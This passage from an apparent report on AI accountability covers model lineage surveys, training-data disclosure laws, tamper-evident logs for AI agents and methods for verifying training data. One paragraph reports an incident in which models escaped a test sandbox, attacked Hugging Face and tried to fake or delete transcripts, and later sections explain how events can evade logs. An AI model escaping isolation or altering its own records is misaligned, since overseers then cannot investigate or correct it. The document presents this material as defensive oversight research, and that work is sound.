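For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and consumers, who use such models in applications on GitHub. They emailed 697 producers and 1,838 consumers in April and May 2026, and 50 producers (about 7%) and 95 consumers (about 5%) answered. About 28% of the producers and 31% of the consumers said they had traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent.

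Respondents could choose several obstacles from a list:

| Obstacle | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information is scattered across sites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Overlapping adaptations are hard to disentangle | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derived models do not clearly link to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |
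| Inconsistent model names | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Producers and consumers of models disagreed about where information belongs, even within one model's repository. For example, most producers put the training configuration in the README file, while consumers most often looked for it in a separate configuration file. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for 16 of 20 types of information. Some of the blanks in automated counts may therefore be information that the maker recorded somewhere the program did not check.

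Nearly two-thirds of the producers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues said deadlines often or always kept them from documenting their models fully. Close to 40% said the same of the technical difficulty of capturing every detail, and only about 13% mentioned worries about competitors. Few people check existing records. To verify a base model, 60% of producers and 40% of consumers rely on the site's metadata, while 24% of producers and 15% of consumers audit the model by hand or inspect its weights. A mistake in one model's card could easily pass to other models built on that model.

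When asked which measures would meet resistance, 60% of producers and 35% of consumers chose mandatory use of SPDX's AI profile, while 32% of producers and 20% of consumers chose tools that generate AI bills of materials. One producer compared tracking every data source to trying "to count every grain of sand on a beach". Consumers worried that the tools would produce inaccurate bills of materials.

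With so few replies, the exact percentages are uncertain, and people who had struggled with lineage may have been more willing to answer. The respondents also publish or use open models, so their answers are weak evidence about large companies with closed models, which have lawyers, dedicated staff and other reasons for keeping quiet.

### Disclosure by leading developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or doesn't. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, including where each kind came from and how the company processed it. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

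The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced many indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, adds that they made several indicators stricter. Some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it withheld both in 2025.

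Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The second group's models are far more widely used as a basis for other models, which inherit the gaps in documentation.

### Would a legal duty produce better records?

People who favour legal duties can accept all of these numbers and argue that documentation should be compulsory because the voluntary approach has failed. The survey gives them some support, since a duty would give makers a reason to set aside time for documentation, and a fixed template would specify what to write and where. A duty might matter even more for large companies. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits have given AI developers an incentive to disclose little about their training data, and such companies are unlikely to disclose more voluntarily.

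Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, with mixed first results. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, and assesses them using 242 measures of clarity, completeness and other qualities. Their companion article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), reports that four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which earned top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for Phi failed, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March.

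So small teams can do the work. The large companies' absence is weaker evidence against mandates than it looks, because the AI Office could not yet penalise anyone. The Office began enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

In California, where a similar law took effect in January 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did publish statements. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) rates Anthropic's the most detailed, but concludes that none is specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright. OpenAI's, as Orr describes it, lists broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and synthetic data. An investigator looking for models trained on LAION-5B could not tell from those categories whether OpenAI had used it. Orr doubts that more detail would be enough, because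 a list of contents does not explain why a company chose them or how anyone could contest the choice.

Enforcement in the EU makes a better test possible. Researchers could apply Blankvoort and colleagues' framework to models released before and after 2 August 2026, and compare the change with the change among models the duty does not cover, such as those a company offers only in other markets. If disclosure improved only where the law applied, that would be good evidence that the mandate works. If the large companies published summaries as general as the Californian statements, that would suggest that a duty to publish produces documents with little information.

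Someone would also have to check whether the summaries are true. Apart from the Data Provenance Initiative's work on licences, the studies above mostly measure whether makers supplied information, not whether it was correct. The AI Office could sample the summaries, demand the experiment-tracker records and dataset hashes behind them, and publish how often the summaries don't match those records and hashes.

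The most direct test of how much the law improved traceability would repeat the LAION-5B search under controlled conditions. Researchers would choose a dataset and persuade several developers to tell them in confidence which models they had trained on it. Investigators without that list would then try to find the same models from public records alone. The researchers would compare the share found before the duty took effect with the share found afterward.

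## The case for logs that outsiders can verify

When an AI system causes harm, the organisation that holds its log is often the one under investigation. BankGPT's audit trail shows that the bank's waiver for an untested prompt template expired on 20 May, a week before the customer received the bad advice. If the bank keeps the trail on its own servers, someone with enough access could change "20 May" to "31 May" before the reviewers open the file. A legal duty to keep logs does not remove the temptation to alter them, and may add to it, because the logs then count as evidence.

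Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who designs public logs, notes that anyone who trusts the operator of a central service must also trust its security practices and whoever controls it in future. The case for letting outsiders check logs therefore does not depend on most operators being dishonest.

The AI system itself can also tamper with logs. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by calling other software, and it may be able to reach the computers that hold its own records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident from 2026 in which OpenAI's models got around the isolation controls of an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised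 message board, and that about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts.

### A chain of three entries

The basic tool is the hash chain from Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Here is a cut-down version of BankGPT's trail, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones have 64):

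| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 March: mortgage-ft-3 goes live with template P-7 | GENESIS | e81d |
| 2 | 6 May: template P-8 may go live without a test until 20 May | e81d | 5b20 |
| 3 | 6 May: P-8 replaces P-7 | 5b20 | c794 |

If a manager changes entry 2 so that the waiver lasts until 31 May, the entry's hash changes, for example to 93af. Entry 3 still contains 5b20, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also break the chain.

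A hash chain does not protect the last entry in a log, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. With a hash chain alone, their program detected the changes at nine positions but missed them at the final event.

More seriously, the bank holds the whole chain, so the manager can update entry 3 as well and leave no broken links. Signatures don't help if the bank's own software signs the entries, since the manager could have it sign the new versions.

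### Depositing a hash with an outsider

Anchoring makes such a rewrite detectable. Suppose the bank sent the latest hash, c794, to an outside auditor on the evening of 6 May.

| | Original | Entry 2 edited | Chain rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash computed from entry 2 | 5b20 | 93af | 93af |
| Hash of entry 2 stored in entry 3 | 5b20 | 5b20 | 93af |
| Hash computed from entry 3 | c794 | c794 | d10c |
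| Are the links intact? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the last hash match the auditor's copy? | Yes | Yes | No |

To escape detection, the manager would need a different set of entries that still ended in the hash c794, and nobody can find one in practice if the hash function is sound. The auditor cannot recover the entries from the hash, so the bank can anchor its log without disclosing anything about its customers.

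The method comes from work on dating documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta wanted to stop people from back-dating digital files, even if the company issuing the time stamps helped them. One of their solutions chained the hashes of all the documents customers submitted. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used the idea since 1995, and includes photographs of Haber with the current hash in the *New York Times*. A hash printed in a newspaper is hard to forge because libraries in many places keep copies, and a forger would have to alter them all.

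Anchoring has limits. If the bank deposits a hash every evening, it can rewrite the day's entries until then. The deposit shows that the entries existed by that evening, but not exactly when someone wrote them. An intruder who takes over the logging software can also write false entries from then on, and the software will chain and anchor them like any others. If the bank loses the log, the auditor's hash is evidence that a log existed but cannot restore its contents.

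### Merkle trees and short proofs

A chain is inconvenient when a regulator wants to check a single entry. The bank has to supply everything between that entry and an anchored hash, which could mean hundreds of thousands of entries. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved this with a structure that Ralph Merkle had devised for a directory of encryption keys. In a Merkle tree, software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This last hash is the root, and the bank anchors it. A tree for eight entries looks like this, with each letter standing for a hash:

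```
                      root
              /                  \
             k                    l
         /       \            /       \
        p         q          r         s
      /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
     a     b   c     d    e     f   g     h
     |     |   |     |    |     |   |     |
     1     2   3     4    5     6   7     8
```

To show that entry 3 is in the log, the bank supplies the entry and three hashes: d, p and l. The regulator then does the following:

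1. Hash entry 3 to get c.
2. Hash c and d together to get q.
3. Hash p and q together to get k.
4. Hash k and l together, and compare the result with the anchored root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the bank anchored the root. The three supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they let the regulator check entry 3 without seeing the other seven entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, are enough to prove membership among a million entries. Bayer and colleagues compare the tree to a knockout tournament, in which each player can prove participation by remembering a short list of opponents.

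The regulator may also want to know whether the bank has changed old entries while adding new ones. Suppose the regulator recorded the root, k, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries and a new root, so the bank supplies l. If hashing k and l together produces the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. This is called a consistency proof. It takes a few more hashes when the old root is not a node in the new tree, but never more than log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, where *n* is the number of entries in the current log. For a million entries, the maximum is 21.

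*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) developed these two kinds of proof for a log whose operator nobody trusts. Earlier designs often relied on a trusted author to sign the data. In this design, the operator publishes a signed root after each new event, and auditors demand proofs that successive roots agree. In a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need an 800 MB file to prove that one event was present, while the paper's prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype processed 1,750 events per second on one processor core.

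They also stress that someone has to carry out the audits. An operator who knows that nobody will check an event can change it undetected. Auditors also need to compare the roots they receive, because the operator could show each one a different log. Their design needs at least one honest auditor.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of these methods is on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies and non-profit organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority it recognises. In August 2011, attackers used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept connections from people in Iran. They had obtained it from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. DigiNotar had the best records of the breach in its systems but had kept quiet about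 it. According to the article *Certificate Transparency*, it had known about the breach for more than a month, and investigators later counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates.

Certificate Transparency requires a public record of every certificate. agwa.name's *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes the usual procedure. A certificate authority sends the certificate's details to several public logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed receipt, which the authority puts into the certificate. A browser will not load the site if it finds too few receipts from recognised logs.

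*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which specifies the system's second version, describes its tree as essentially the one Crosby and Wallach proposed. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for. Anyone with a receipt can demand an inclusion proof, and if the log cannot produce one, the receipt is evidence of the log's misconduct.

Certificate Transparency operates at a scale few AI operators would need. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that many of the logs hold over two billion certificates and that Tuscolo, the first log built to a newer and simpler design, costs about $10,000 a year to run. So the cost of the cryptography is a weak reason for an AI operator to avoid it.

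People who use the logs still have to trust them to some extent and check them diligently. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of a log to different people, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party until better checks are available. Several later designs also have independent witnesses sign the root. Even large technology companies can fail to check diligently. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina CA issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company learned of the certificates from outside reports, some of them on the Certificate Transparency mailing list, and found no evidence that anyone had misused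 them.

Certificates are public documents, but a bank cannot publish its customers' conversations. An AI log therefore has to let outsiders verify that a record is unchanged without automatically letting them read it.

### A flight recorder for agents

The Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, makes this separation. Whenever an agent calls a tool, such as a database or a payment service, the recorder writes an event with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the automatic rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. The sources field could help an investigator trace a harmful action to a document with malicious instructions hidden in it. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because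 some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, which in the main tests contained 100 events. It then combines the root of each tree with the result for the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *H* is the hash function, *M*ₜ is the root of the tree for batch *t* and *R*ₜ is the value it anchors. If the operator later removes a whole batch, the next anchored value no longer fits. The anchor is a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The events themselves stay with the operator in encrypted form, each with its own key, so an auditor can read three events out of a thousand without gaining access to the rest. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

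Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the recorder with a plain log:

| | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| 99th percentile | 31 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Edited, deleted or reordered events detected | 0% | 100% |
| Second versions of the log detected | 0% | 100% |

Recording adds a median of about 27 microseconds per event, which is negligible beside the time most tools take to respond. The 30-millisecond delay occurs once per batch, when the recorder signs a deposit, and operators could run this step in the background. For the test in the last row, the researchers created a second, internally consistent version of the log. Their program could detect such versions only by comparing them with the anchored values, and it detected none when the researchers switched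 anchoring off.

These measurements are mostly of simulated agents. Only the timing test included real ones, with 38 events from five coding tasks. The price of anchoring is partly a projection. The researchers measured the computing work for 100 deposits on a test network, then assumed fees and exchange rates to arrive at $2.30 per 100,000 events. The same deposits would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

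They also planted failures in simulated logs and tried to find them again. A text search of the plain log for checks by automatic rules returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. This advantage comes from the named fields, which an operator could use without cryptography.

The researchers did not test the blockchain against other anchors, and they don't recommend it for every case. They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. If the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper. A public blockchain makes most sense when a dispute arises between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. The bank and its regulator could probably do without one.

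*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a log for people who run agents on their own computers. It recorded an action in about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds and handled about 400 actions per second, a rate limited mainly by writing each action to permanent storage before continuing. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. When Zhang changed an event directly in the database, the event's proof failed. PunkGo protects users against their agents, but someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the entire tree. Because PunkGo does not yet anchor its roots elsewhere, an outsider has little protection against a user who does this.

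Brömme's black box is only a design, with no measurements. He warns that when several agents deposit hashes at once, the order of the hashes on a blockchain may depend on fees and network delays, so an investigator should not read it as the order of events. He would have a central controller number the events first. He would also anchor important events, such as human approvals, immediately and routine messages in periodic batches.

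### Receipts signed by the receiving service

In these designs, the record still starts with the agent or with software beside it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should write the record, much as a shop issues a receipt. Imagine a customer whose personal agent, run by a software company, applies to a bank for a mortgage. The protocol, called Sello, would work as follows:

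1. The agent presents a signed permit that contains the customer's public encryption key.
2. The bank checks the permit and processes the application.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and reply. It encrypts the receipt so that only the customer can read it, then signs it.
4. The bank sends the receipt to a public log, whose roots independent witnesses also sign.
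5. The customer finds the receipt by searching for a hash of the permit, checks the signature and the inclusion proof, and decrypts it.

The software company can alter its own logs but cannot forge the bank's signature. The receipt also makes it hard for the bank to deny later that it received the application. A thief who stole the bank's signing key could not pass off a false receipt as older than it is, because the protocol uses the time when the public log accepted the receipt.

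On a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and its owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in roughly 32 seconds of computing time. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures exclude the time a public log would take.

The evidence for the four designs is uneven:

| Design | Measured | Proposed or projected |
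|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Time, storage and detection of tampering, mostly with simulated agents; computing work per deposit | Prices in dollars; protected hardware for the recorder |
| Figuera | Size of receipts; time to create and verify them | Access for regulators; signals that reveal missing receipts |
| Zhang | Time, throughput, size of proofs and response to tampering on one computer | Outside anchoring; defence against the computer's administrator |
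| Brömme | Nothing | The whole architecture |

None of them reports a trial in which auditors or regulators used the records to investigate a real incident.

### Events that never reach the log

The main objection to this approach is that an investigator can verify every entry in a log and still not know whether events are missing from it. If the duty risk manager approved template P-8 by telephone and nobody recorded the approval, BankGPT's trail has no broken link, because the next entry contains the hash of the previous recorded entry.

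Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, it never enters the chain. An outsider can detect a missing batch, but not an event that the operator left out before building the tree. Brömme adds that compromised software could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Proving what went into a model's training poses a similar problem.

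Zhang claims that PunkGo's log is complete only for permitted actions that an agent submits and has the budget to perform. In a test with 20 actions, PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted ones and none of the five forbidden attempts, as Zhang intended. An investigator therefore couldn't use the log to find out whether the agent had tried to exceed its permissions. PunkGo also accepts the agent's own account of what it did outside the system.

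Certificate Transparency largely avoids the problem. An authority can keep a certificate out of the logs, but browsers that require logging will reject it. Most AI outputs go through no such check, so a customer can act on BankGPT's advice whether or not the bank has logged it.

The bank could adopt another part of the system by giving customers a signed receipt with each answer. If the bank later failed to prove that the conversation was in its log, the receipt would be evidence of the gap. This would require the bank to issue receipts reliably and customers to keep them.

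Receipts from receiving services go further, because the operator does not control whether they exist. If an agent applies for a mortgage, moves money or changes a file on another company's server, a participating service will record it even when the agent's log is blank. If the bank rented its model instead of running it on its own servers, the provider could also sign a receipt for every prompt and answer, so the bank could not hide a conversation by deleting its own copy.

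But the events that mattered most in the BankGPT case, such as the waiver, happened inside the bank. No outside service received a request, so none could have signed a receipt. An agent that works entirely within its operator's systems would leave an empty public log, and Figuera acknowledges that the owner could not tell such an agent from one that had done nothing.

A receiving service can also have its own interest in the outcome. In a dispute over how the bank handled the mortgage application, the bank's receipt would be good evidence against the software company but weaker evidence in the bank's own favour. A service could collude with the operator too. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, which helps only if at least one of those services is honest.

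Even when a receipt exists, its owner may not find it. An inclusion proof shows that one receipt is in the log, not that the log's operator has returned every matching receipt. An operator could return ten receipts out of twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Owners could download the whole log and search it themselves, or services could send each receipt to several logs. Figuera also points to work on signed search results, in which the operator attests that the list is complete. The current version of Sello does not guarantee that search results are complete.

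The larger obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Figuera sees little reason for services to start issuing these receipts unless regulators require them or payment systems release money only when a receipt exists. A payment rule would work much like the browsers' refusal of unlogged certificates, at least for actions that involve a payment.

For actions inside the operator's systems, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The operator then couldn't replace the recorder with a version that skips events without outsiders being able to tell. They have not built this, and an agent with another route to the same tools could still avoid the recorder.

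Without such hardware, investigators need a source outside the log to learn which events the log should contain. Brömme proposes that a monitor check for missing events wherever an independent source makes that possible. For BankGPT, the customer is one such source. If she saved a copy of her conversation, the reviewers can check whether the bank's log contains it.

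## Proving what a model was trained on

Customers can save their conversations with BankGPT, but nobody outside the bank has their own record of its training run. In the audit trail, the bank states that its training software produced mortgage-ft-3 from the provider's base model and a set of call transcripts. A signature would show that the bank made this statement, but not that it is true. The signature would still be valid if the bank had skipped some of the listed transcripts or added calls from customers who had refused permission.

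The most direct check is to repeat the training. But a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers together, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The repeated runs would also differ slightly from the originals. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need less computing power. Each requires the verifier (an auditor or regulator, for example) to trust something other than the trainer's word, such as a statistical pattern, a recording program, a chip or a piece of mathematics.

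### Re-running parts of the training

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, originally as a way to settle who owns a model. During training, the trainer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment. It later gives the verifier the checkpoints, the data in the order of use, and the training settings. The verifier picks a segment of the run, repeats the training from the checkpoint at its start, and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. Choi and colleagues give the comparison as

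error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖),

where *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the trainer's two checkpoints, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both runs and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts any error below a chosen tolerance.

That tolerance also leaves room for cheating, and other researchers later showed that false proofs could pass. The scheme was designed to stop forgers who use less computing power than honest training would take. This is a sensible assumption about someone who has stolen a model, but a company that wants to hide its training data may have a much larger budget.

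*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need to tolerate small numerical differences between the original training run and the audit. The trainer calculates at a higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in borderline cases. An auditor who copies those choices gets exactly the same weights, even on a different type of graphics processor (GPU). Each side puts the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

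The method worked on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run before the search can begin. The method might suit a client who suspects a training service of cutting corners, but it would be far too expensive for a regulator with hundreds of models to check.

### Brief overfitting as evidence

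Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. A trainer must prove to the verifier which data produced a given set of weights, and the proof must be reliable even if the trainer has a large budget for deception. They do not claim to have fully achieved this, and describe their tests as an opening proposal.

They begin by taking away some of the trainer's freedom. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, and a program generates both from a number called the seed. A trainer who could choose the seed freely might search for starting weights, or a false dataset, that appear to lead to a model it has already made. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the seed from the data:

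*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples, and *r* is a random number that allows the trainer to make several runs on the same data. If the trainer changes one character in one example, the seed changes, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the data. The trainer can no longer adjust a false dataset bit by bit until it fits.

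The verifier then has to check that the checkpoints match the declared order. For this, Choi and colleagues use a pattern they found in language models: just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has not seen. They measure the advantage as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on text *d*),

where the loss measures how badly a model with weights *W* predicts a text. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 and the loss on a particular transcript is 3.05, *M* is 0.15 (these numbers are invented). On average, *M* peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the text. It then fades, though finished models can keep faint traces of their training order.

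In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and saved 18 checkpoints. They then simulated several kinds of deception:

| Deception | Result of the memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the checkpoints of two different runs | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly | The weights jump at the join |
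| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The usual peaks are missing | None in the loss on held-out text, which can look normal |
| Leaving out declared data | Flags a segment with as little as 5% missing | Re-running the segment confirms it |
| Adding undeclared data | Detects nothing | Re-running exposes it, if the verifier picks the right segment |

These tests use about 1.3% of the original training's computing power when the verifier samples 1% of the data in each segment. That figure excludes any segments the verifier re-runs. The memorisation pattern also appeared in public models with up to a billion weights, and was clearer in the larger ones.

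The last row of the table describes the most serious weakness, which is that the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. A large addition in one segment causes an unusually big change in the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection. Their method therefore can't rule out that a model was trained on a copyrighted book or a few dozen forbidden phone calls. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because the trainer can't commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet. And the verifier needs the training data, weights and code, which a bank could hardly hand over without strong safeguards.

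### Training Witnesses

In September 2026 Liu and Sharma (2026) published *Training Witnesses*, which addresses both additions and confidentiality. A recording program runs beside the training software on the trainer's own computers and writes a certificate. The certificate opens with hashes of the starting weights, the training code and the recording program itself. Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one batch of data. For each step, the recorder does the following:

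1. Record fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data and the optimizer state (figures that the training algorithm carries over from earlier steps).
2. Let the step run, then record fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. Compute a random number from the entries so far to decide whether to check this step. In the experiments, it checked 1% of steps.
4. If it selects the step, restore the earlier weights, repeat the step with the declared code and data, and compare the results.
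5. Add the entry to a hash chain and sign it with a key that it never uses again.

The trainer must commit to the result in item 2 before anyone knows whether a check will follow, so it cannot cheat only on the unchecked steps. The fingerprints at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, which prevents the trainer from adding an unrecorded step.

Hashing every weight after every step would be slow, so the recorder multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the much smaller product. A trainer could in theory alter the weights without changing this product, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such alteration must change many weights in every row it affects, which makes a random check more likely to detect it. A verifier can later hash the finished model the same way and look for the result in the certificate.

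### Searching the certificate for a text

The recorder fingerprints the data so that people can search it. It slides a window of *L* tokens along the text, moving one token at a time, and computes

*F* = *t*₁*a*ᴸ⁻¹ + *t*₂*a*ᴸ⁻² + … + *t*_L (mod *p*),

where each *t* is the number that stands for a token, *a* is a fixed base and *p* is a large prime. With toy values of *L* = 3, *a* = 10 and *p* = 97, the tokens 5, 2, 7 give 527 mod 97, which is 42. If the next token is 4, the window moves on to 2, 7, 4 and gives 80.

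Suppose a customer had refused to let the bank train on her call. An auditor with the transcript could compute its fingerprints and search the certificate for them. In an inclusion query, a match would be evidence that the bank used the call. In an exclusion query, finding no match would mean that the bank did not use that text, provided the bank had made the certificate honestly. The search finds only exact wording. If the bank had replaced her name before training, the windows without the name would still match, but a summary of the call would probably produce no matches.

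What a verifier can establish depends on how much the trainer releases:

| The trainer releases | Can outsiders confirm what the training data was? | Can they confirm that test questions were not in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data, training procedure and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, but not the training data or procedure | No | Yes |
| Only access to the model's answers | No | No |

Test questions matter because a model trained on them will score misleadingly well. Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly for researchers, who often cannot afford to reproduce one another's results. They also run a public leaderboard for certified models. The last row describes most leading commercial models. Without the weights, an outsider can't match the model to its certificate.

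### How reliable the certificate is

If the recorder checks a share *p* of the steps, and *k* steps used something other than the declared data, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of detection is 1% for a single false step, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. The certificate is therefore strong evidence against large-scale deception, but a bank that hid one batch of forbidden calls would probably go undetected. Checking more steps would raise the chance of detection but take more work.

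Liu and Sharma replaced, added and removed training sequences to test detection on models with 100 million weights. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain for the amounts of data that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Choi and colleagues' test did not reliably detect additions. The proven guarantee is weaker for alterations designed to preserve the weights' fingerprint, so Liu and Sharma also tried to produce such alterations. The fingerprint revealed every attempt they report, including those that pushed the model close to collapse.

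They measured the overhead on models with up to 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The measurements covered 100 million tokens, a small fraction of a full training run, and they did not repeat the detection tests at this model size.

The largest uncertainty is whether the recorder is safe from the trainer, who controls the computer it runs on. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that nobody can forge its behaviour, extract its keys or modify it unnoticed. They had an AI agent, Kimi K3, spend eight hours trying to produce a false certificate, and it failed. They did not commission a professional security audit, and a company with a valuable secret could spend far more than eight hours trying.

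### Secure hardware

The recorder would be harder to attack if it ran in protected hardware, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest for agents' logs. Such hardware runs a program in an isolated area that even the computer's administrator cannot alter. Nvidia's H100 GPUs support this isolation.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) uses such hardware for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Banks might do this to detect fraud without showing each other their customers' transactions. For each task, the hardware signs a record with hashes of the input data, the code and the output. An auditor joins the records into a graph, much like the PROV graph for mortgage-ft-3, and checks that every output matches the next task's input. If a bank skipped the program that removes personal information, that program's record would be missing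 from the graph, and the auditor could tell without seeing any of the data.

The system reduced training speed by less than 12% on models with up to 124 million weights. For a simulated project with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds of training, the auditor's computer took 19 seconds to check the signatures and build the graph.

The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas by observing side effects such as timing. Guo and colleagues' design therefore keeps the signing key in a separate security processor, so that an intruder who read everything in the protected area still could not forge a record. This needs changes to the chip's built-in software that only the manufacturer can make, so they tested a substitute with slightly weaker security. They exclude attacks by someone who takes the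 security processor apart.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the trainer's hardware or software, only the mathematics and its correct implementation. For a training step, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and weights. These are short fingerprints that prevent it from changing either later.
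2. It rewrites the step as equations between whole numbers, calculated modulo a large prime. Matrix multiplications become long sums. Functions that don't fit into simple equations become look-ups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
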